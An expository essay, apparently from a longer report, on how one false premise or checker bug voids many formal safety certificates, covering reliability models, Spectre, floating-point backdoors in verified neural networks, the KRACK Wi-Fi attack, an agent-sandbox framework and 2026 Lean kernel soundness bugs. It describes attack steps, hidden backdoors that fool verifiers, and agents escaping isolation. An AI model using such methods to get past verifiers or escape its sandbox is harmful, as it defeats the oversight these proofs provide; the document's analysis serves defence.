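If λτ is 0.01 and β is 5%, the first term is about 0.00003 and the second is 0.00025. Shared causes therefore account for nearly 90% of the total probability, although they produce only one failure in 20. An analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the probability by a factor of about eight. Rausand and Lundteigen show that the second term is the same for a system of three sensors in which at least two must work, so rearranging the sensors does not reduce it.

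In this example a shared cause increases the risk, whereas in the hospital it reduced the chance of an overdose. The effects differ because the plant is in danger only if both sensors fail, which a shared cause makes more likely. In the hospital, one bad dose is enough to injure a patient, and for a given average failure rate, a shared cause makes it less likely that any bad dose will occur. When several safeguards protect against the same action, their shared assumptions are dangerous, as in the plant, because they make it more likely that all the safeguards will fail together.

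The beta-factor model also differs from the hospital case because, as Rausand observes, either one component fails or they all do. A false clearance rule makes only one dose in a thousand harmful. The binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, is closer to the hospital case. In it, random shocks hit a group of identical components, and each component has a certain chance of failing at a shock, just as each dose has a chance q of doing harm under a false rule. Rausand mentions that analysts disagree about whether to record a common-cause event when no component fails. In the hospital, such an event would be a false rule that injured nobody.

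*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta factor model to software in digital control systems. Software is a natural source of shared failures because identical copies of a program contain the same bugs.

Rausand criticises the beta-factor model because it keeps the total failure rate fixed. When an engineer protects the sensors against shared causes, β falls, and the formula then gives a higher rate of individual sensor failures even though the sensors are no worse. The comparison between the two hospital chains is similarly artificial because it sets δq equal to ε. A chain that corrects its clearance rule lowers δ without adding errors elsewhere, and a proof and an estimator need not be equally risky on the average dose.

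### The chance that the argument is wrong

The formula for the shared case already has a use in aviation. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, ask why certifiers trust aircraft software that nobody could test for long enough. The safety target is that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which may mean 100 million to a billion flights. They write the probability that software gets through n flights without failing as

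p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

Here p is the probability that the software has no faults, so 1 − p corresponds to δ. The result never falls below p, however large n becomes. If the certifier is 99% sure the software has no faults, the chance of a failure-free lifetime is at least 99%.

To get the same assurance over 100 million flights from a failure rate, a certifier would have to establish that the rate is below about 1 in 10 billion per flight. Flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand flights. Arguing that a fault is absent has an advantage here, because people can gain confidence in that claim by examining the design. But Rushby and colleagues add that certifiers and the public also want some protection in case the software does have a fault. That requires some estimate of q, which is hard to obtain and justify, although a worst-case calculation can partly replace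 it.

Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to scientific claims that a disaster is very unlikely. Such a claim gives the probability of the disaster X on the condition that the argument A behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if it is, the true risk is just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. When an argument concludes that a disaster is impossible, all of the risk comes from that possibility, and it equals δq in the notation for a single dose.

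"Probing the Improbable" divides the failures of an argument into an inadequate theory, an inadequate model and a wrong calculation. In a safety proof, the proof checker deals mostly with calculation errors. Models can be wrong even in well-understood fields. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7.

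Ord and colleagues' main case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. An influential safety analysis put the risk that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the stated risk. The accelerator had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The analysis had used the Earth's survival as evidence, but if the Earth had not survived, nobody would be there to observe it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the activity is dangerous. Ord and colleagues claim only that people cannot take the stated figure at face value.

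### Why δ is hard to estimate

The chain has only one clearance rule, which is either true or false. Records of past doses cannot show how often such rules are false, although they can show how often overdoses occur. To estimate the probability that the rule is false, someone has to decide which other rules, proofs or arguments are comparable.

Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers to imagine 100 software systems that have met a given group of requirements, and to estimate how many might ever fail because of a flaw those requirements should have caught. Ord and colleagues use retractions as a rough guide. One statistical model implied that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all applied as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a lower bound on serious errors, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Neither comparison is close to a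 machine-checked proof about drug clearance. The choice of estimate matters because the chance of an overdose over many doses is δ, which differs tenfold between the two ends of the retraction range.

Reliability engineers have had the same trouble with β, despite decades of experience and an international data exchange that began in 1994. Rausand notes that common-cause events are so rare that statistically significant results are hard to get. Engineers therefore often use checklists to estimate β. One from 1987 gives values from about 0.1%, if every factor gets the best grade, to 30%, if every factor gets the worst. The checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 allows 0.5% to 5% for the logic units of a safety system and 1% to 10% for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that its scores seem somewhat arbitrary and are unexplained.

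Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate such a probability for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. They used a small fragment with seven components, whose main claim is that within seven days the world would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and the developer would take the model offline. To be 95% confident in this claim, a reader must be about 99.3% confident in each component, whether the calculation multiplies the confidences or adds up the doubts. With lower example figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main pieces of evidence, multiplying gave an overall confidence of 20% and adding up the doubts gave zero. Barrett and colleagues conclude that putting numbers on confidence is difficult, although trying to do so can improve the argument.

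The people who know an assumption best may be unable to see what is wrong with it. If the pharmacologists had thought of the second drug, they would have changed the rule, so their estimate of δ has to cover mainly problems they have not thought of.

The conditional failure rate can be even harder to estimate, because it depends on how the world behaves when our description of it is wrong. Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider as an example. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they think few people would dispute that "we really have very little idea" what that chance is.

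A rough range for δ can still rule out some claims. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. No plausible value of δ is nearly that small, so the figure reflects the risk if the physics is right and accounts for almost none of the risk that the physics is wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers routinely have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. The hospital may be unable to tell whether δ is 0.1% or 1%, but it still has to decide whether to switch on the pumps.

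## How one wrong model or specification reaches every certificate

When the AI system certifies a dose for Patient C, it does not prove that C clears at least 4 litres of blood an hour. It cites the clearance rule, which the pharmacologists wrote into the world model once, and applies it to C. The proof checker therefore accepts a conditional statement:

if every adult clears at least 4 litres an hour, this dose keeps C below the cap.

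The certificate applies only if the rule is true, so it stays correct even after doctors prescribe the second drug and make the rule false. The other 99,999 certificates in a run of 100,000 doses depend on the same rule.

Nothing inside the system reveals the error. The expected drug level on a nurse's screen comes from the same equation and the same rule. If engineers test the system on simulated patients drawn from the world model, every patient clears at least 4 litres. Only a fact from outside the model, such as a blood test that shows C at 12 milligrams per litre, can contradict the rule. Someone has to monitor the system by collecting such facts and comparing them with the rule.

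Adding the fact to the model without removing the rule would make things worse. The model would then contain both "every adult clears at least 4 litres" and "this adult clears 2.5". In ordinary logic, any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so the checker would accept a certificate for C at 400 milligrams an hour. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* addresses a related problem. If the model of a tool allows no outcome from some starting state, then "every outcome is acceptable" is true simply because there are no outcomes. The framework therefore also requires the agent to prove that the model allows at least one outcome. This doesn't help when the premises contradict each other, because the agent can then prove that an outcome exists, too.

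### What decides the reach of a false premise

How far the error spreads depends on how many proofs use the premise and how often reality departs from it. Suppose that one dose in a hundred goes to a patient whose clearance the second drug has pushed below 4 litres, and that one in ten of those doses is large enough to take the patient past the cap. Multiplying the two gives 0.001, the conditional failure rate in the earlier calculation. The hospital could also have built its proofs on other premises:

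| Premise used in the 100,000 proofs | Void certificates | Doses where the premise is wrong about the patient | Overdoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every adult clears at least 4 litres" in all of them | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| The same rule in 80,000, a fresh clearance test in 20,000 | 80,000 | 800 | 80 |
| "This patient clears at least 4 litres" in all of them | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Replacing the premise with a measurement reduces every figure. Rewording it for each patient cuts the void certificates by 99% and saves nobody.

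### Spectre and the missing parts of the processor

In January 2018, a false premise of this kind came to light, one that a large amount of software relied on. When a program reaches a branch that depends on a value still being fetched from memory, the value can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive, so a modern processor predicts which way the branch will go and continues along that path. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and restores its registers. Engineers had assumed that the discarded work did not affect security, because the program's final results are the same either way.

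Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed that the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. One version of the attack works like this:

1. The attacker repeatedly asks a victim program for valid positions in a table, until the processor predicts that the program's range check will succeed.
2. The attacker asks for a position far outside the table, where a secret byte is stored. While the table's length is still on its way from memory, the processor runs ahead and reads the byte.
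3. Still running ahead, the processor uses the byte to choose which entry of a second table to load.
4. The range check fails and the processor discards the results, but the loaded entry stays in the cache. The attacker times reads from the second table, and the one fast read gives the byte away.

Kocher and colleagues used code of this type to read the entire memory of a victim program they had written. They also wrote a JavaScript program that read data from the browser process running it. They confirmed the flaw on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based phone processors, and estimated that billions of devices contained vulnerable chips.

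Only the guarantees about secrecy were no longer justified. Cryptographers had long known that a program's running time can reveal a key, so they responded with constant-time programming, in which secrets may not affect the program's branches, the memory addresses it uses, or the inputs of any instruction whose speed varies. Software can check this property automatically, but the standard version of the property assumes that the processor runs instructions in the order the program specifies. *Cassandra* (2024), a proposal for protecting cryptographic programs, describes a decryption loop. A processor that wrongly predicts the end of the loop can skip the remaining rounds and leak the confidential data before the program has finished processing it.

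*SoK* (2021), a survey of Spectre defences, shows a constant-time snippet that works only on public data, yet an attacker can use it to extract secrets from anywhere in the program's memory. The constant-time proofs are still correct about a processor that runs everything in order, so they still support a guarantee on simple chips that do so. They do not show that the program keeps its secrets on a chip that speculates. Cauligi and Disselkoen (2019), in *Constant-Time Foundations for the New Spectre Era*, concluded that constant-time was now "far less useful" in its existing form. They proposed a stricter definition that covers speculation and puts the details of the processor under the attacker's control, so that a proof does not have to describe them. Their checking tool found violations of this definition in real cryptographic libraries.

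The assumptions behind proofs about what a program computes still held, because the processor does restore the correct results. CompCert's proof, for example, establishes that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires, but it does not cover what remains in the cache.

### How the seL4 project responded

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the part of an operating system that keeps programs apart, and its developers had proofs on both sides of this line. They had proved that the kernel's code meets its specification, that programs cannot change data without permission (integrity) and that programs cannot read data without permission (confidentiality). According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, only the confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The developers add that they know this assumption to be false.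 The theorem therefore covers only the channels in the model, which include the kernel's own storage but exclude timing.

On that narrow reading, the confidentiality theorem still held after Spectre, as did the other two. But on every affected processor, it no longer supported the broader guarantee that secrets do not leak between programs. The theorems also protect less than they seem to. *Crisis*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, warned that a breach of confidentiality can lead to a breach of integrity. An attacker who reads an administrator's password can log in and change files with full permission without violating the integrity theorem.

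The group acknowledged that an ordinary program could use Spectre against the kernel, and that programs running on seL4 could "unequivocally" attack each other. It began adding instructions that block or clear the processor's branch predictions. On Intel-type processors it left the clearing optional for each program because it greatly reduced speed. The group also wrote a patch for Meltdown, a related flaw that let programs on Intel processors read the kernel's memory. This slowed the kernel but required surprisingly little change to the formal model. To make the kernel easier to verify, the developers had avoided function pointers, which choose the next piece of code while the program runs. The group thought this might also protect the kernel from one variant of Spectre.

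Two members of the group, Qian Ge and Gernot Heiser, published a paper in September 2017 arguing that processors leaked information and that operating systems could not fully prevent it. The false assumption was therefore documented before the attack became public, which helped the group say quickly which proofs it affected but did not protect any program.

The seL4 project's longer-term aim, according to a 2020 reply on its mailing list, is to remove timing channels systematically instead of patching each published attack. Its method is time protection, in which the kernel gives each program its own share of the cache. Where the hardware cannot be divided, the kernel clears it before the next program runs and waits for a fixed time so that the clearing itself reveals nothing. The Intel-type and Arm processors the group tested could not clear some of the relevant parts at all.

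*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes an unfinished proof of time protection. The proof relies entirely on a new contract in which hardware makers promise the missing operations. An experimental RISC-V platform, developed with ETH Zürich, now provides them. The new theorem will cover leaks that the old one left out, but it will have its own shared assumption that the chip meets the contract. It will not apply to the many processors whose makers have not promised these operations.

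Spectre thus left secrecy guarantees unsupported on a huge number of machines. The experiments show that attackers could steal data from these machines, but not how often anyone did. An attacker needs some way to influence what the victim's machine runs or reads, and the victim's code must contain a suitable sequence of instructions. The slowdown from the patches was more widespread, since it also affected people who had not been attacked.

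### Verified neural networks on real hardware

Spectre exploited speculative execution, which the machine models had left out. The models used to verify neural networks include the right operations but use real numbers instead of the floating-point numbers the networks run on.

A network that labels images may change its answer if someone alters the pixels very slightly. Verification tools try to prove, for a given image, that no alteration below a set size changes the label. The proof treats the network as a formula over real numbers, but the deployed network normally uses floating-point numbers. These have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after each operation. In 32-bit floating point, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 equals 16,777,216. The order of additions can therefore change the total, and that order depends on the hardware, the library and even the number of images processed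 at once.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this gap to attack a verified network. They darkened an ordinary image until the verifier MIPVerify only just certified it as robust. A brightness change of less than one part in ten million would have lost the certificate. They then found the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the label, and added tiny random changes until rounding errors in the real software changed the label. They constructed such images for several ways of running the same network in PyTorch, a widely used library. MIPVerify also rounds its calculations, so its own errors contributed to some extent.

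*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) separates the two sources of error. It calls a verifier theoretically sound if it is right about the real-number formula, and practically sound if it is right about the deployed network. Theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, because even a verifier with perfect arithmetic would be describing the formula rather than the deployed network.

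To demonstrate this, they hid backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy. Each backdoor depends on a sum whose result varies between machines. In the hardest case, the network adds 512 ones, then a number so large that adding 1 to it has no effect, then subtracts the large number. Adding from left to right gives 512. Starting with the large number gives 0, because each 1 is lost when it is added. The network behaves normally when the sum is 512 and mislabels nearly every image when it is 0.

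A typical verifier puts upper and lower bounds on each step and allows for rounding, but it follows only one order of addition. In the left-to-right order every step is exact, so the bounds narrow to 512 and exclude 0. Szász and colleagues prove that, under any rounding rule, such bounds can miss the deployed machine's result if the machine may add in any order.

Three of the five backdoors built for the tests respond to the order of addition, and the other two respond to 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The order backdoors ran in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two processor types and two batch sizes. Eight verifiers in ten configurations then checked the backdoored networks on the first 100 images of a standard test set.

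| Backdoor | Where it took effect | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | wherever the machine used the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order 1 | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3 | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

When a backdoor took effect, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. With the Order 1 backdoor on a graphics processor running PyTorch, the network failed when it received images one at a time but worked when it received them in batches of ten. Szász and colleagues attribute the four detections of the Order 2 backdoor to luck, since the theory does not guarantee that those verifiers would catch such a backdoor.

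Strictly speaking, the false premise of exact real-number arithmetic voids nearly every certificate from these verifiers, because a network on ordinary hardware rarely produces exactly the real-number result. The discrepancy is usually tiny in a network that wasn't designed to exploit it, and Jia and Rinard had to move an image extremely close to the boundary before it mattered. It becomes dangerous when someone designs a network to exploit it, which requires control of the network and some knowledge of the machine that will run it. Jia and Rinard think this is realistic, because a company might use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier. The experiments harmed nobody, and Order 3 never took effect in any of the environments. Order 3 is still a counterexample to the guarantee, because the verifiers had no grounds for ruling it out.

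A proof could cover the deployed network if the machine always added numbers in one fixed order and the verifier used the same order and rounding rules, but the certificate would hold only for that setup. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is practically sound when the order varies unpredictably.

### A correct proof of too little

In the Wi-Fi failure of 2017, attackers exploited behavior that the specification did not rule out. Every theorem remained true, and the failure did not depend on any mistake about the machine.

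WPA2 was the security standard for most protected Wi-Fi networks. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 researchers published a formal proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets the phone and the access point each be sure of the other's identity.

Vanhoef and Piessens (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, exploited what happens just after the agreement. When the phone receives the third message, it installs the new key and then numbers each packet it encrypts. The same number must never be used twice with the same key, because the two packets would be scrambled in the same way, and someone who could guess the contents of one could work out the other. Radio messages often get lost, so under the standard, the access point sends the third message again if it receives no reply. An attacker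 within range can block the reply. The phone then receives the third message again, reinstalls the same key and restarts its packet numbers from the beginning.

The attack does not violate the proved properties, because the attacker never learns the key and never impersonates either side in the handshake. The formal model left out the installation of the key, and the specification did not require devices to install it only once. The proof still supports the claim that the key stays secret, but devices that followed the standard could not guarantee what users cared about, that nobody nearby could read their traffic.

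Vanhoef and Piessens found that every Wi-Fi device they tested was vulnerable to some variant of the attack. With the most common form of encryption, an attacker could decrypt and replay packets but not forge them. Two other forms allowed forgery as well. Android 6.0 fared worst because the attack made it install an all-zero key. Windows and Apple's iOS were safer than products that followed the standard. They violated it by ignoring the repeated third message, so the main attack failed against them, though a variant against another handshake worked.

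How much harm followed is uncertain. The attacker had to be near the victim, many websites added their own encryption, and manufacturers could fix the fault with a software update. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry body that certifies Wi-Fi products, said when the attack became public that it had no evidence of malicious use. That is only moderately reassuring, since someone who decrypts radio traffic leaves few traces. But there were certainly far more vulnerable devices than any plausible number of victims.

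### Meeting a contract and being safe in the world

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes the gap between a proved rule and a safe result. In its framework, a program called the Airlock records what the tools report and runs an AI agent's requested action only if the agent proves that the record will still satisfy the contract. The theorem about the record holds for any agent, even a malicious one. A conclusion about the world requires two more conditions.

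Fidelity means that the record remains a valid description of the world. Adequacy means that whenever a valid record satisfies the contract, the world is safe. If w is the state of the world and s is the record, adequacy says:

if s correctly describes w, and s satisfies the contract, then w is safe.

Fidelity can fail even when the record stays the same. Suppose an entry records that a hotel has confirmed a room, and the hotel later cancels. The entry is still true if it means "the hotel issued a confirmation", but it becomes false if it means "the room is still reserved", even though no software has changed it. Spectre is a similar failure, because a secret can leave a program while everything in the machine model looks correct.

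Adequacy fails when the contract omits something people need. A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring that their dates match. The agent could then prove every booking correct and still deliver a useless trip. The WPA2 handshake failed this way. An engineer can prove the formula for adequacy once somebody has defined "safe" mathematically, but people still have to decide whether the definition covers what they want.

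The floating-point attacks break another of the framework's assumptions, that the model of each tool covers everything the tool can do. The verifiers' model allowed for 512 but not for 0, which the deployed network could produce.

### Assumptions that travel with reused parts

In the framework, a premise can also spread through work that different people do for different purposes. A developer can package a tool with its model and proofs as a module, and others can build contracts on it without repeating the proofs. Each module also comes with conditions that the surrounding services must meet.

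Suppose a payment module records every payment instruction before sending it. The proof that this record is complete assumes that nothing else can submit an instruction. A thousand customers use the module, each with their own contract and budget. If the payment company starts accepting instructions through a second channel, the assumption becomes false for all thousand, even though nobody has changed a contract, a proof or the module. The number of customers who lose money depends on who uses the second channel.

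A module that reads email may infer from an empty mailbox that no messages are waiting. This inference holds only if the mail service keeps every unprocessed message available. One change to the service's deletion policy could make the inference wrong in every contract that depends on it.

The framework's proposed tree links each guarantee to its conditions and to whoever is responsible for them. When a condition changes, people can follow the branches to the affected contracts. Combining two modules also requires checking that neither interferes with the other in ways its proofs did not allow for. This check must be repeated for each combination, so reuse reduces the work but does not eliminate it.

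seL4 provides a real example of a condition that nobody has yet proved. Researchers verified the main message loop of Microkit, a library for programs that run on the kernel. Their proof assumes that the kernel's functions behave as the reference manual describes. Sison points out that the kernel's own proofs do not establish this. They show that the code matches a formal specification, and nobody had proved that the specification implies those descriptions. The missing proofs are almost complete for some important cases. The premise may well be true, so this gap has not voided any guarantee, but every program that someone verifies on top of Microkit inherits it.

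A shared premise can also become false because the world changes. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) gives an example from Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security. Its certificates rest on expert judgement instead of proof. An evaluator may accept a known, unfixed flaw if exploiting it would take more effort than the certificate is meant to withstand, and that effort includes the attacker's time and expertise. AI systems reduce both. Yet evaluators review a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, not when attacks start to take less effort. The same drop in effort can therefore undermine certificates for products that share no code, though only those with a usable flaw become easier to break into.

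The most widely shared condition in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* is isolation, which requires that an agent can affect the world only through the Airlock. This condition lets one set of proofs cover every agent, because engineers don't have to predict what any particular agent will try. If an agent finds another way out, it can act without submitting a proof, and the safety theorem no longer applies to any contract in that deployment. Agents escaped their isolated environment in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, and the breach did damage. It didn't void any certificates, because Kang and Kim treat that environment as tested, not proved safe.

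## When the proof checker itself is wrong

Every certificate in the hospital chain also depends on the proof checker, which is a program and can have bugs. The hospital estimated the chance of a fault in the checker at 0.1%, compared with 0.7% for the world model. A figure that low is plausible because the designers of proof assistants, the software in which people write and check formal proofs, have tried since the 1970s to keep the part of the program that must be correct very small.

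### A large search and a small kernel

Finding a proof is hard, and checking one is comparatively easy, so a proof assistant splits the work. Search programs called tactics may try thousands of steps, and they don't have to be simple or reliable. They must output any proof they find as a proof object, a complete record of the argument in a fixed formal language. A much smaller program, the kernel, accepts the proof object only if every step follows the rules of the theory. As long as the kernel works, a bug in a tactic can waste time or leave a theorem unproved, but it can't establish a false theorem. In the hospital, the AI system does the searching, so nobody has to trust it.

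Paulson (2017) traces this design to Robin Milner's "LCF approach", which lets users add their own proof-building code without risking correctness. Paulson's own system, Isabelle, refines that approach. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) produce a proof object that a second program can recheck later.

In both, checking a proof is a kind of type checking, the test that stops a programmer from adding a number to a name. Each statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. Suppose the AI system has a proof that Patient C clears at least 4 litres an hour, and a function that turns any such proof into a proof that 35 milligrams an hour is safe. The kernel then only has to confirm that the proof has the type the function takes.

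Kernels are small next to the rest of a proof assistant, but they aren't simple. A kernel has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing, as 2 + 2 and 4 do. It also has to handle inductive types, which a user defines by listing every way to build a member. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Lean's kernel generates the rule of induction for each new inductive type. Checking a definition becomes intricate when one inductive type occurs inside another.

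### What a proof of False does to the other certificates

In these systems, False is an inductive type with no constructors, so there is no legitimate way to prove it. Anyone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of False anyway can use it to prove any statement Q by cases. This requires showing that Q holds for each constructor of False, and since there are none, the kernel accepts Q with nothing further to prove.

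A soundness bug that yields a proof of False would let the AI system certify any dose, even when every premise in the world model is true. Contradictory premises would also let it certify any dose.

Once people know about such a bug, the kernel's acceptance no longer shows that a valid proof exists, so all 100,000 of the chain's certificates come into doubt at once. But an honest proof doesn't use the bug, so it is still valid and a correct kernel would also have accepted it. The hospital can repair the kernel and rerun the stored proofs. Honest proofs will usually pass, and staff can concentrate on any that fail. Rechecking the proofs didn't help in this way when the clearance rule became false.

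Rechecking proofs also takes little computing time. Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs many Lean checkers on the same tests, includes Mathlib, a very large library of formal mathematics. In late 2026, after the year's repairs, the official kernel accepted all of Mathlib in about 34 minutes of processor time, and the fastest checker needed about one minute. A hospital could recheck its proofs only if it had kept them, and rechecking would come too late for any patient who had already received a bad dose.

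### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026 Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, search for proofs of False. It found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda, a separate Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and one in lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself. Stérin warned that the searches relied on unequal expert tips, so the counts for Rocq and Lean aren't a fair comparison of the two.

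Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, then argued that an attacker would have to defeat all the independent kernels at once.

The next flaw came to light in July. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and Patrick Hulin, with help from the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, found that such a program could make the official kernel accept False. According to the 22 July release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), this gave attackers no new capability, because a hostile program in the same process as the kernel could already cheat in more direct ways.

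Lean defends against hostile programs with a tool called comparator. According to the Lean Language Reference, a person first writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. Comparator then builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox and exports the proof object as data. A kernel checks this data outside the sandbox, away from any hostile code. The official kernel does this by default, and Reservoir's *Comparator* lists nanoda as an optional addition. Hulin's flaw did not work against comparator.

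On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Both Lean and nanoda accepted the "disproof". In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian reproduced much of de Moura's account of what had gone wrong.

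The proof used two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check certain parameters that the definition of an inductive type never uses. nanoda checked them but didn't verify a type name. Kumar's proof took an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted and put it where the official kernel didn't check. nanoda's bug had been made public and fixed about a week earlier, so only an out-of-date copy accepted the proof. lean4lean had the official kernel's bug because its author had carried over that part of the code.

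Gopinathan, who had also tested lean-zip, reduced the trick to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The Lean developers pushed a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that an attacker could exploit the bug even through comparator. Paulson declined to gloat in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

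The developers then went through the kernel themselves. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists three more soundness bugs, one of which also affected comparator users. Eleven days later a patch closed another three routes to False, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes them:

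- The kernel's test of whether two expressions are equal deliberately misses some true equalities. It may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. The kernel stored its answers in a way that joined up such chains, so its verdict on A and C depended on what it had compared earlier. A crafted input used this to obtain an inconsistent rule of induction.
- Lean restricts what anyone can extract from a proof, so the kernel has to ask whether an expression is a proposition. In some cases where it couldn't tell, it answered no instead of rejecting the expression, and the restriction no longer applied.
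- The third flaw was in the Lean runtime, where the lean-zip tests had also found a fault. The runtime counts the references to each object, and this count could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could turn the resulting corruption into a proof of False.

The patch also replaced an old version of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic on large numbers, because its bugs could make Lean unsound in rare cases. Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, contains the same three repairs and adds further defensive checks.

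In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 displaying its usual marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The flaw was in a low-level function for cutting up strings. Trail of Bits stresses that it was not a kernel soundness bug, but it would still have misled a user who relied on the marks on the screen.

### How independent the kernels were

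The following flaws are the ones for which there is some evidence about a second kernel.

| Flaw | Location | Did a second kernel have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two found by Stérin, March | nanoda | The search found none in the official kernel |
| One found by Stérin, March | lean4lean | The search found none in the official kernel |
| Unchecked parameter (Collatz), July | Official kernel | lean4lean did, nanoda did not |
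| Unchecked type name (Collatz), July | nanoda | Unrelated to the official kernel's flaw |
| Order-dependent comparison, August | Official kernel | nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| Faulty test for propositions, August | Official kernel | nanoda did; the developers believe lean4lean did not |
| Overflowing count, August | Lean runtime | nanoda was unaffected |

De Moura's argument is correct but incomplete. A false proof does have to get past every kernel the user runs, but Kumar showed that the kernels don't need to share a flaw. If each kernel has some flaw at the same time, one proof object can contain a separate trick for each. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have stopped this proof, so running a second kernel did help, but only for users who kept it current.

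The two flaws may also have surfaced together for a reason. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that models strong enough to find the official kernel's bug had only just become available. If he is right, a new model can be a common cause that leads attackers to discover independent mistakes within the same few weeks. Users would then have little time to repair one kernel before someone broke the next.

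The faulty test for propositions is the clearest evidence against full independence between nanoda and the official kernel. Bailey wrote nanoda separately, in another language, yet it accepted the same bogus proof. The table lists four flaws in the official kernel or its runtime, and nanoda had one of them. Even if those four were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of the official software's flaws that nanoda also has would run from under 1% to about 81%.

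The reported flaws came from people and AI models trying to break the official kernel, so they aren't a random sample either. Such a search may favour the most intricate parts of the theory, where two programmers are likely to make the same mistake, and the sample would then overstate how often kernels share flaws. It may instead pick up quirks of the one program under attack, and the sample would then understate how often they do. The counts show that separately written kernels sometimes share flaws and that a second kernel adds some protection, but they can't provide a figure for the hospital's risk calculation.

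lean4lean provides less independence than nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that its author derived it directly from the official kernel, so it probably shares some bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". It is also a Lean program, so it ran on the runtime with the overflowing count. Any two checkers can share flaws through a runtime, an arithmetic library or a processor, even if their authors never read each other's code.

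In late 2026 Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, but many of these are variants of one another. For example, nanobruijn started as a copy of nanoda, according to the arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*. The arena's tests include 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one of them, and six accepted the same one. Those six are written in five programming languages, so writing them in different languages did not prevent a shared mistake. The official kernel, nanoda, and lean4lean rejected all 97, partly because some of the tests reproduce bugs that these checkers' developers had already fixed.

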